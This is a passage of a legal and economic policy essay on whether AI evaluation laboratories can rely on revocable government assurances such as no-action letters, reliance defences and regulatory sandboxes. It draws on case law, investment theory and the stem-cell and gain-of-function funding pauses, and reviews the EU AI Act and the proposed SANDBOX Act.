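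In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973), usually called *PICCO*, the defendant company had discharged industrial pollutants into a river. The Army Corps of Engineers' regulations suggested that a discharge broke the statute only if it impeded navigation. The trial judge would not let the company show that it had relied on those regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should have, even though it thought the Corps had probably misread the statute.

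Lower courts have kept the defence narrow. In the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, a defendant must show that a government agent actively misled them about the law and that they reasonably relied on what the agent said. The agent must also be responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing that law. An assurance about hacking from a government body that tests AI models but has no role under the CFAA would probably fail that last requirement.

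Courts have also rejected the defence when an official gave a mixed message or when the defendant had supplied false information. State officials generally cannot excuse a breach of federal law, because they speak for a different government. By the same logic, a federal letter would do little against a charge under state law. People also cannot rely on an assurance given to somebody else. One defendant in a wildlife-trafficking case pointed out that federal agents had let other missionaries bring snakes into the country in their luggage, but the court was not persuaded. A contractor whom the laboratory forgot to name could be in a similar position.

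The defence could help a laboratory where the law is unclear. The CFAA does not define access "without authorization", so a prosecutor's written statement that a planned test is not unauthorised access would resemble the police officers' reading of "near" in *Cox*. The law on CSAM leaves much less room. If a statute plainly makes possession a crime, an official who permits it is waiving the law, and *Cox* gives the police no power to do that.

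A related defence, public authority, covers people who break the law at the government's request, such as undercover informants. A laboratory might try to use it if an agency had commissioned the hacking test. But courts require that the official who approved the conduct actually had the power to do so, even if they appeared to have it. The Third Circuit, for example, rejected the defence of an informant caught with a large quantity of cocaine. He said two officials had given him permission, but only more senior officers could have done so.

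### Bad advice in civil cases

Outside criminal law, people who rely on official advice usually lose in court. They may argue *estoppel*, a rule that stops one side from going back on a statement after the other has relied on it. The rule works between private parties but has almost never worked against the federal government. According to *209. Estoppel*, a page from the Department of Justice's archived manual for civil cases, no Supreme Court decision has ever applied it against the government.

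In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984; opinion on FindLaw), a non-profit home health care provider dealt with the government through a private intermediary, which was supposed to pass on the government's instructions. The provider followed the intermediary's incorrect advice about what it could claim from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The Court let the government recover the money, but stopped just short of saying that estoppel against the government could never succeed.

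The U.S. Supreme Court was harsher in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to work overtime as a school bus driver. He asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing the pension. The employee described a rule that Congress had repealed four years earlier and gave him an outdated official form with the same mistake. Richmond earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court refused to restore them because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay only what Congress has authorised. It noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government it had ever reviewed.

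A laboratory facing a penalty would have a stronger case than Richmond in one respect. Richmond wanted a payment that the statute forbade, while the laboratory would be asking the government not to impose the penalty. Justice White drew this distinction in a separate opinion. He thought *PICCO* might have been an estoppel case, because the courts there had only stopped the government from using a discretionary power against one defendant. The majority left the question open.

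Agencies must also give fair notice before they impose penalties. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against broadcasters in the swearing dispute, because the broadcasters could not have known when they aired the material that the agency would consider it indecent. Lower courts appear to have used the *Raley* defence only in criminal prosecutions, but Price would extend it to civil penalties, since fines can be severe too.

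Congress can solve this problem by statute. The majority in *Richmond* listed several statutes that protect people who rely on official advice, and one of them, the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, gives unusually broad protection. An employer sued over unpaid wages has a complete defence if it relied in good faith on the Labor Department's written interpretation or on its enforcement policy. The defence applies to suits by employees as well as by the government, even if the department later changes its position or a court decides that the interpretation was wrong. The CFAA contains no comparable defence.

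### Why a promise protects less than an interpretation

A promise not to enforce gave marijuana growers little protection in criminal trials. Between 2009 and 2013, the Justice Department issued memoranda that de-emphasized prosecuting people who followed state law. Some growers still faced federal charges, and courts repeatedly refused to let them rely on the memoranda, which had never stated that growing marijuana was legal. A Montana judge acknowledged that federal officials' statements, though vague and heavily qualified, had convinced people that they could enter the business safely, some of whom then faced mandatory sentences of at least five years.

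Price defends these rulings, though uneasily. He argues that Congress decides what is illegal and the executive decides which violations to pursue. If a promise not to prosecute became binding as soon as somebody relied on it, a president could cancel a statute by inviting people to break it. English kings once claimed a similar power, but the US Constitution denies it to presidents by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully.

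He finds the same reasoning in *United States v. Smith*, an 1806 case. The government prosecuted a man for preparing a military expedition against a country with which the United States was at peace. The man offered evidence that the executive branch had known of the plan and approved it. Justice William Paterson, who presided at the trial, ruled the evidence irrelevant because the president could not authorise what the law forbade.

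Price distinguishes a promise not to enforce from a statement that conduct is legal, because interpreting the law is often part of the official's job. People usually ask for such statements because they want to obey the law, and punishing them would discourage others from asking. Courts can also review many formal statements of legality in advance, whereas decisions not to enforce often go unreviewed. Price therefore sees the risk of later prosecution as a substitute for court review in checking officials who promise too much.

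The Fifth Circuit's later ruling on PredictIt complicates that argument. Duncan held that a no-action letter is a form of permission that courts can review. If so, then by Price's logic the letter's holder has a somewhat better claim to rely on it. No court seems to have drawn that conclusion in a prosecution.

Mary Fan, a law professor, argued in 2015 for a broader defence, under which people could rely on a state's decision to legalise something if federal officials had openly gone along with it. Price answers that federal officials had no power to go along with it. He compares this situation to the southern states' racial segregation laws, which federal officials also left largely alone for decades. That inaction did not entitle anyone to rely on those laws.

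A letter to a single laboratory leaves the statute in force for everyone else, and the next administration can end the letter whenever it likes. It would lose only the power to punish tests that its predecessor had approved in writing. Price rejects a general version of this rule, which would protect whatever people did before a policy ended, because a president could still suspend a law for an entire term. That objection is strong against protecting reliance on a national marijuana policy, but much weaker for a single letter. He half concedes this, since he accepts that protecting an assurance to one party poses little danger to a statute, and that no-action letters might sometimes support a defence.

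He would still limit that defence to assurances that conduct is lawful. Even individual letters should be treated strictly, because an administration that disliked a statute could suspend much of it by writing them as often as the SEC's staff did in the 1960s. The reply therefore works best for an agency that grants relief rarely and publishes its reasons.

Courts have not adopted it, so a laboratory should ask for an interpretation wherever the law is unclear enough to allow one. A letter stating that "staff do not regard this test as unauthorised access" would be more useful in a criminal trial than one stating that "staff will not recommend enforcement". It would also be harder to get, because staff can write a no-action letter without deciding what the law means. Price thinks courts should be less forgiving of organisations with good lawyers, and a laboratory that had negotiated the wording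 of its own letter would have difficulty claiming to have misunderstood it.

### Five years is longer than a presidential term

For most federal crimes, including those under the CFAA, prosecutors have five years from the offence to bring charges, while a president's term lasts four. A test conducted on the first day of one term is therefore still open to prosecution for the first year of the next, and a test conducted on the last day stays open throughout the next term and for a year after it. If a laboratory's model broke into a server today, in December 2026, prosecutors could bring charges until December 2031, almost three years after the next president takes office.

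The owner of the server has two years to sue under the CFAA, counted from the intrusion or from the discovery of the damage. If nobody notices the break-in for three months, as in the case Martin describes, the owner may have three more months to sue. Federal CSAM felonies have no time limit for prosecution, and England generally has none for serious crimes.

An administration that never made the promise may see no reason to honour it, and, as Price puts it, one executive cannot give up another's enforcement authority. *Reliance Defenses in the Trump Era and Beyond*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, describes how federal priorities reversed after President Obama left office. Immigration enforcement increased, regulatory enforcement fell, and people who had applied for protection from deportation could not be sure what would happen to them.

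In practice, agencies have usually kept their word. A survey of federal agencies in the early 1970s, which Price cites, found that they generally protected people who had justifiably relied on their advice, even when the advice was not binding. He worries that this custom will weaken as enforcement becomes more partisan. A laboratory that had complied with the terms of its letter would still be an unattractive target for enforcement, because a jury might sympathise with it and the case would deter future applicants. The risk of enforcement is greater if the test harmed somebody and a new administration wants to show that it takes AI accidents seriously.

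A pardon is the one promise that would bind the next president. It can cover federal crimes that nobody has yet charged, but only after they have happened, so no president could grant one before a test. It also would not stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges or the server's owner from suing. In *The Enforcement Mess*, Price (2020) raises the possibility that Congress could let officials suspend criminal statutes. A suspension would change the law itself while it lasted, so people would not have to depend on a prosecutor's restraint.

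A new administration could use the laboratory's application for the letter and its later reports to the staff as evidence in a prosecution, because both would describe the test. The immigrants who applied for relief under President Obama faced the same danger, since they had given the government their names and addresses. A judge who supported the programme described collecting these details as "good policing".

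Price argues that due process should prevent the government from using information it obtained by promising not to enforce the law. Take Care's *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement* makes the same argument for marijuana businesses that reported to state regulators. Prosecutors could still bring a case but would have to prove it with evidence they found independently. This is a proposal for what courts should do, so a laboratory would be safer with a written limit on how the agency may use its application, agreed before it sends anything.

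## How does revocable relief affect what researchers invest?

Like PredictIt's backers, a laboratory must spend most of its money before it knows whether its permission will last, and it would recover little of that money if the permission were withdrawn. Economists call such costs *sunk*.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory of these decisions in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They showed that investors may be right to hold back from a project whose expected return exceeds its cost if they cannot undo the investment, will learn more later and are free to wait. By investing today, they give up the chance to learn more before deciding, and that chance is worth something.

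### A laboratory that costs 10

Suppose a laboratory costs 10 to build and yields 4 at the end of each of five years, after running costs. The units could be millions of dollars, or whatever value a funder puts on the results. The laboratory has no resale value, and a gain in year five counts as much as a gain today. If the permission is secure, the laboratory earns 20 over the five years, which is 10 more than it cost to build.

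Now suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the agency withdraws the permission before that year's results are in. The laboratory has an 80% chance of collecting its first 4, a 64% chance of collecting the second, and so on, down to 33% for the fifth. Its average earnings are 4 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410 + 0.328), or about 10.8, so its expected gain falls from 10 to 0.8. If the yearly risk is 30%, average earnings fall to 7.8 and the laboratory expects to lose 2.2.

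Next, suppose the agency must always let the laboratory finish the year in progress. The first 4 is then certain and the second is 70% likely even at the higher risk, so the expected loss of 2.2 becomes an expected gain of 1.1.

| Yearly risk of withdrawal | Expected gain if work must stop at once | Expected gain if the laboratory may finish the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
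| 30% | −2.2 | 1.1 |

The right to finish saves one year's yield of 4, but only if permission is withdrawn. At a 30% yearly risk, the chance of a withdrawal within the five years is 83%, so the right is worth 83% of 4, or about 3.3. At a 20% risk it is worth about 2.7. The right therefore matters most to laboratories whose permission is most likely to be withdrawn. It also raises the yearly risk at which this laboratory would break even from about 22% to about 36%. A payment of 4 on withdrawal would be worth the same to the laboratory.

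Notice of revocation has to be long enough for researchers to finish their study, though. If a study takes a year to produce a usable result, 30 days' notice saves it only when no more than 30 days of work remain.

### Waiting, building small and giving way

Suppose the same laboratory faces an election, with a 40% chance that the winner will end the permission within the first year and a 60% chance that the winner will leave it alone for good. If the laboratory builds now, it spends 10 and earns 20 only if the permission survives, for an average gain of 2. If it waits a year, it loses one year's yield and can earn at most 16. But it then spends the 10 only if the permission has survived, so its average gain is 60% of 6, or 3.6. A sensible director therefore waits, even though building now would pay on average, and nobody tests that year's models.

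The director could also build a smaller laboratory that costs 3 and yields 1.6 a year. Under secure permission it would gain only 5, half as much as the large one. With a 20% yearly risk it gains about 1.3, more than the large laboratory's 0.8, because it recovers its cost in under two years instead of two and a half. So even when the large laboratory is still worth building, the risk can make a cheaper and less useful one the better choice.

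Another danger is what economists call the *hold-up problem*. Once one party has sunk its money, the other can demand better terms. If the agency imposes new conditions that cost 3 a year after the laboratory has opened, the laboratory will probably accept them, because earning 1 a year is better than earning nothing. Over five years it will still lose 5. A director who foresees this may not build at all. The agency may be acting in good faith because it has learned of a real risk, but the laboratory loses the same amount either way. The CFTC's staff read PredictIt's letter more strictly over the years, when PredictIt's partner Aristotle had already paid for a larger platform.

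An agency that wants future applicants has some reason to revoke relief sparingly. That reason is weaker when new leaders do not want the programme to continue.

### When the alternative is a ban

The analysis so far compares revocable permission with secure permission. If the real alternative is prohibition, revocable permission is an improvement, because its expected gain is 0.8 and a prohibited laboratory gains nothing. Some laboratories will therefore open that otherwise would not. PredictIt, for example, would probably never have opened without its revocable letter.

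The best evidence that temporary relief can attract money comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox for financial firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses firms' different entry dates to compare their funding before and after entry with that of firms outside the sandbox. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

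An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), describes the data, which cover capital raised by British financial technology firms between 2014 and 2019, and reports that the effect was strongest for small and young firms, about which investors know least. Entering the sandbox also brought in more first-time investors and a larger share of foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed the regulator's guidance less. The sandbox seems to have helped by giving investors information about the firms and by lowering the cost of dealing with regulation.

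The regulator chose the entrants, so some of the 15% may reflect firms that were about to do well anyway. The comparison with similar firms reduces that problem but cannot remove it, because the regulator saw things in the applications that researchers could not. However, the 15% is too low if the comparison firms also benefited from the arrangement. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive externalities, meaning benefits to those outside the arrangement.

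Neither study tests whether the regulator's power to end a trial deterred investors. Both measure the effect of joining a sandbox when firms outside it could still seek an ordinary licence, so they do not show the effect of being exempted from a ban. Investors were also mainly funding a product that the firm hoped to sell for years after it left the sandbox. A laboratory whose tests are illegal without relief cannot offer funders a similar prospect once the relief ends.

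### The 2001 stem-cell policy

The most careful evidence on research that depends on a political decision comes from work on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2000, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications for federal money to study them. President George W. Bush's administration took office in January 2001 and put the applications on hold. That August, Bush announced that federal funding for this research would be limited to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money.

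*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tries to measure how much American research the policy prevented. An NIH report had singled out 16 important early articles on the cells, and the study counts the later papers that cited them. A paper that built on those discoveries would almost have to cite at least one. The study sorts the citing papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States or abroad. It does the same for about 50 articles on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998 after American discoveries, but the policy did not affect it, so its later history suggests how the American share of stem-cell research would have developed without the policy.

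American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The gap narrowed to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. These figures compare American work with foreign work, so part of the gap may come from other countries speeding up.

The result also depends on the comparison field. Measured against research on animal and adult stem cells, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, so changes in one field would affect the other. That is a fair reason, but it also means that some of the missing research had moved to those other kinds of cells.

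The timing suggests that uncertainty caused some of the harm. Furman and colleagues assume that a paper appears six months to a year after the work begins. If so, scientists had started work on most of the papers published in 2001 before the August announcement. Doubt about what the next president would do is a likelier cause than the announcement itself, and the authors accept that uncertainty may have discouraged research independently of the policy. Even this explanation is a little strained, because work on some of the 2001 papers must have begun in early 2000, when prospects for federal funding were improving.

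Rich institutions coped much better than others. At the 25 leading American universities, output fell by an average of 33% and recovered almost completely after 2003. Elsewhere, it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its scientists kept a separate laboratory for work that federal money could not support. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dipped in 2001 but not afterwards.

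A duplicate laboratory is a sunk cost that exists only because of a rule. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells turn into brain cells, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field". The work took time and drew resources from his other projects. He would have needed private donors, new staff and a second set of equipment.

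*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* notes that other researchers have disagreed about whether the policy made the United States fall behind at all. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. The Bush policy was more restrictive than the NIH's plans in 2000, but more permissive than the policy of earlier years, when the federal government paid for none of this research. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on it. Furman and colleagues use what American scientists had come to expect as their baseline. That is the right comparison for a laboratory that already has permission and fears losing it, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the starting point were a ban.

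The recovery in stem-cell research may also overstate how well AI testing would recover from losing an exemption. American scientists replaced federal money with private money, which the law allowed, but a donor cannot give a laboratory a new promise not to prosecute. The laboratory could work with a foreign partner, but only if the tests were legal in the partner's country.

### Doubt after a two-week stop

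In August 2010 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against federal funding of stem-cell research, and the NIH stopped paying for it. The suspension lasted only from late August to early September, according to Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011), but the lawsuit continued.

That November, Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed 370 American stem-cell scientists, asking separately about the brief ban and the continuing doubt over future funding. The university's *Ongoing Policy Uncertainty is Detrimental for Stem Cell Scientists* reports that they were more likely to say the doubt had substantially affected their research plans than to say the ban had. They had put off new projects and new hires. According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 of the 370 were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell research, 34 were moving away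 from it, and 44 said uncertainty was impeding further work.

This is close to what Dixit and Pindyck would predict. A scientist who has already hired a team can often manage for two weeks without money, but one who is about to hire has good reason to wait for the decision. More people delayed than left, which also fits their theory.

The survey is weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Scientists were describing their own plans, they had an interest in a ruling that restored the money, and there was no unaffected group to compare them with. About one in seven reported a delay, which is a modest share, but the 370 included people who worked only on less controversial cells, so the share among those directly exposed was probably higher. Levine recommended a clear legal basis for the funding, and his results support that recommendation better than they support any particular estimate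 of the harm.

### Three years without risky virus research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. The disputed experiments make viruses more dangerous or easier to catch, so scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. They resemble dangerous-capability evaluations because, in both, researchers deliberately bring out something harmful to prepare for it.

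In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing them to stop. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. The federal health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) stopped work under contracts outright but made the pause voluntary for work under grants. An agency head could allow an exception in writing, but only for research "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

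The NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. That is too few for the kind of statistical study that Furman and colleagues did, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* called the extent and impact of the pause unclear. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony from the scientists involved.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a flu researcher at the University of Wisconsin, already had government approval for more experiments on how bird flu spreads when the pause began. He told NPR (2014) that those experiments would stop and that he needed guidance from the NIH on whether the pause covered some of his other projects. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital received an order that also stopped her surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, KBIA (2014) reported. The next month, the health department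 said that surveillance should generally continue. Sutton, a virologist, had just finished bird flu studies that went through layers of special review. He told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald.

These complaints come from people who lost something, but other scientists were pleased. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" because he thought the experiments too dangerous. He saw less investment in this research as the purpose of the policy. The benefits the country gave up are also uncertain. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that such research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

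The pause was a response to accidents in 2014, when government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with a deadly one. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous. The pause therefore interrupted some scientists' experiments because of mistakes in other people's laboratories. This should worry even a careful laboratory, because the yearly risk in the worked example would depend partly on how everyone else in the field behaves, which no single laboratory can control.

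Scientists also could not plan around the announced length of the pause. The government expected its review to take 12 months, but Grens reported in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that the pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. In 2012, flu researchers had agreed to stop certain bird flu experiments for 60 days but did not resume them for a year. A laboratory like the one in the example would earn only 8 if it lost three of its five years, so it would not recover the 10 it invested.

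Even the 2017 settlement did not last. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a new policy, and the following month the NIH suspended funding for this kind of research until the policy was ready. This time the NIH accepted no requests for exceptions. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its deadline for the policy. By August 2026 the White House had a policy that would end all federal support for the research from mid-November, according to Infection Control Today (2026). A virologist who set up a laboratory after the 2017 decision had about seven and a half years before the money stopped again, enough time to recover many investments but not to build a whole career on the research.

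As with stem cells, the government withdrew funding, not legal permission. Privately funded scientists could continue because the federal policies covered only government-funded work.

### Staff, subjects and AI testing

People are often the hardest part of a laboratory to replace after a pause. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) found that when a laboratory's NIH funding lapsed for more than 30 days, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, a 40% increase. Scientists had mostly expected the delayed money to arrive, so a withdrawal with no promise of return would presumably drive away more people.

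Younger scientists seem especially vulnerable to funding disruptions, but the evidence is weak. In the pilot survey *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, 46.7% of respondents listed no longer wanting a research career among their concerns, and 60% were considering research abroad. All the percentages for that question would fit a sample of just 30 people, and those most upset by the cuts may have been the most likely to respond.

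Researchers can also protect themselves by changing what they study or how they describe it. In early 2025 the US government released a list of undesirable words. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found that economists at universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation then sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts. They were still receiving funding, so the possibility of losing it was apparently enough to change what they wrote. Similarly, AI testers told Longpre and colleagues of researchers who chose safer subjects to avoid trouble.

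There is little direct evidence on how revocable permission affects investment in AI testing. No study appears to have compared laboratories that have secure permission with those whose permission can be revoked, or counted the projects that people abandoned because an assurance might not last. The closest event is Anthropic's pause of outside cyber evaluations in 2026, but it lasted only weeks, and there seem to be no published figures on the testers' losses. Any estimate of how strongly AI laboratories would react is therefore a judgement.

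Some features of AI testing should soften the effect of revocable relief on investment. A laboratory can rent much of its computing power by the hour and stop paying when the work stops, which a virologist cannot do with a high-containment building. Many tests also take only weeks, so a laboratory may get useful results before anyone withdraws its permission. A laboratory with insecure relief would therefore have reason to rent everything, run short tests and publish quickly.

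Revocable relief would discourage work that is slow to produce results, such as repeating one hacking test on every new generation of models, keeping a secure site for the most dangerous experiments, or training people to tell a real intrusion from a simulated one. AI developers could still invest in this work because they can move the staff and machines to other projects if a permission ends, which an independent laboratory usually cannot do. If the stem-cell pattern holds, revocable relief would leave frontier testing mostly to the developers and a few rich institutions, and the public would have fewer outsiders to check what developers report about their own models.

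## Can regulatory sandboxes host frontier safety research?

An independent laboratory might expect more security from a regulatory sandbox than from a no-action letter, because a sandbox usually has a statute behind it and its permission lasts for an agreed period. Governments are now building sandboxes specifically for AI, but most of them are for companies that want to bring a product to market, and they relax the regulations that hinder it. A team testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network has no product to sell, and the laws that worry it most are criminal statutes, which sandbox officials generally have no power to suspend.

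### From application to exit

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed sandbox procedure. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes what happens before, during and after a test.

Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks job applicants. The company applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox, and the authority must answer within three months, according to Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. The two then agree on a sandbox plan. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, conditions and length, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57*.

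During the test, the authority's staff supervise the company, look for risks to applicants' rights and advise on what the Act requires. The plan may let the company try the tool on real applicants. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the bodies that later check the finished product must take the report "positively into account", so the company should get to market sooner.

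A hacking evaluation could go through the early stages of a sandbox without much trouble. The laboratory would describe the experiment, agree on how to contain the model and work with a supervisor who had seen other tests go wrong. The laboratory would gain little from the final stage, because it has no product awaiting approval. It would want to publish its results, but the exit report becomes public only if the authority and the laboratory both agree.

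### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would create one federal sandbox under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, includes the full text in its entry *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025).

An applicant would list the federal rules it wanted waived and explain the benefits and risks. OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to the agencies that enforce those rules, and each agency would have 90 days to decide, or 120 with an extension. If an agency missed its deadline, OSTP could presume the agency did not object. Under the CFTC's rule on letters, by contrast, silence does not count as approval. OSTP would then have 45 days to supply a written agreement, and the waiver would not start until the applicant entered into it.

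If every office took all the time it is allowed, a laboratory would wait about five months for a waiver, or six with the extension. A waiver for a single model would arrive too late, so evaluators would need one that covers a type of test on any future model.

An agency that refused would have to explain which risks it feared, how likely they were and why it could not approve part of the request. The applicant could appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to rule and could overturn the refusal. The director could also propose waivers without waiting for an applicant. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, notes that if an agency turned down one of these proposals, OSTP could appeal and decide its own appeal. This odd arrangement might benefit AI testers. Anyone could apply to use such a waiver once it was in force, so a sympathetic director could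 open a single waiver to many laboratories.

### How secure a waiver would be

A waiver would last two years, and the holder could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless the holder had broken its agreement or circumstances had materially changed. The second exception could weaken this guarantee considerably, because a laboratory's models and tools would soon change.

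The bill's biggest improvement on a no-action letter is its rules on withdrawal. OSTP could withdraw a waiver only if the holder broke its agreement and did not fix the breach within 30 days, or within a longer period if OSTP allowed one. AGORA's text also classes withdrawal as final agency action, so a laboratory would avoid the argument over court review that divided the judges in the PredictIt case.

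Other provisions are less favorable to laboratories. The list of reviewable decisions includes granting a renewal but not refusing one. People who objected to a renewal would therefore have a clear route to court, while a laboratory that OSTP turned down might first have to argue that it could sue. The government would also owe nothing for business losses if OSTP withdrew a waiver.

The waiver would protect its holder from penalties only while it was in effect and the holder was keeping to its agreement. A laboratory that broke a term could therefore face penalties before its 30 days were up. It is also unclear whether an agency could, once a waiver expired, punish tests that the laboratory had run under it. The laboratory could argue that nobody can break a waived rule, but it would want that point in writing, since prosecutors could still bring charges years after a test.

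The bill's reporting duty would also be a problem, because the deadline could pass before anyone noticed the incident. A holder would have 72 hours from the time of an incident to report it if it harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive trade practice. If a laboratory had to report the data theft that Martin describes, which nobody noticed for three months, it would have missed the deadline long before it discovered the theft.

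However, an agency considering a hacking test might not have to weigh the risk of data theft at all. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", and copying files causes no physical harm. These definitions would suit a delivery robot that might run into a customer's fence better than a hacking agent, whose most likely victim is a company that has never heard of the test.

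### Which laws the bill could waive

Steptoe and Kraus point out that the waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance but not statutes. The CFAA, the ban on breaking digital locks, the laws on CSAM and state laws would all still apply, and the owner of a server that a model had entered could still sue.

The bill could still offer some protection from criminal liability. A waiver would protect its holder from both criminal and civil enforcement of the rules it named, and some federal crimes consist of breaking an agency's rules. Export controls are probably the best example for AI testers. Congress created the offence, but Commerce and State Department regulations determine what needs a licence.

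A laboratory that tests models for knowledge of chemical weapons and employs a foreign chemist could ask for a waiver of the licence requirement for transcripts that stay inside the building. On a plain reading, the bill would allow one. The departments would probably refuse, and an OSTP director who overruled them would take a considerable political risk. Other parts of export law might also be obstacles.

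To apply, the laboratory would also need a business that was incorporated or had its main base in the United States, so a university team might have to set one up. The waiver would have to concern an AI product, service or development method, and the bill defines a development method as a business model or production method. A company that sells safety evaluations could call them a service, but a professor who ran the same tests for a journal article would have more difficulty qualifying.

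Either of them could probably show a benefit, because furthering AI development would be enough. But the programme's stated purposes, which are new AI products and methods, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, do not include safety research.

### The dispute over deregulation

Cruz promoted the bill mainly as a way to compete with China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warned that a Chinese victory in AI could lead to a world order built on surveillance. The committee, which he chairs, presented the sandbox as a way to free developers from outdated or inflexible federal rules.

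The rules that business groups want to relax indicate who would use a regulatory sandbox. Kraus took several examples from responses to an OSTP consultation. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to loosen the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. The Business Roundtable wanted the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver. There is a reasonable case for changing those rules, though Kraus suggests that self-driving cars need new standards rather than none. None of the rules in these examples prevents anyone from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

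Two of the bill's supporters mentioned uses closer to safety research. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, Meta welcomed a scope broad enough to include research, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that sandboxes could let companies test technical methods for evaluating AI. So the industry might be happy to see evaluations in a sandbox, but neither Meta nor the Alliance named any regulation that currently prevents such evaluations.

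Opponents mostly see the bill as deregulation in disguise. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (Alvarez and Conner, Center for American Progress, September 2026) calls it an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill's definitions support the claim that it is broad. They cover any product or service that uses AI even in part, so an airline or a drug company could seek relief from rules that have little to do with AI. OSTP would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, which each house could approve by a simple majority.

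In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin objects that the White House could give exemptions to individual businesses as political favours. The Center for Progressive Reform announced in December 2025, in *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*, that dozens of public interest groups had written to congressional leaders against the bill. A letter on the website of the WGA, a screenwriters' union, argued that ten years was far longer than any pilot could need.

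J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would make public safety optional and let companies skirt accountability. That is slightly overstated, because companies would have to agree in writing on how to reduce the risks, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, so Branch's concern about safety is reasonable.

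Nabil (2025), who supports sandboxes, offers the most useful criticism for a laboratory. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, he argues that regulators should learn from a sandbox which rules to change, and that this bill has no effective way to turn those lessons into reform. He also objects that the bill lacks clear admission criteria and that OSTP has neither the enforcement powers nor the expertise of specialist agencies. An OSTP official would be poorly placed, for example, to judge whether a practice network could contain a hacking agent.

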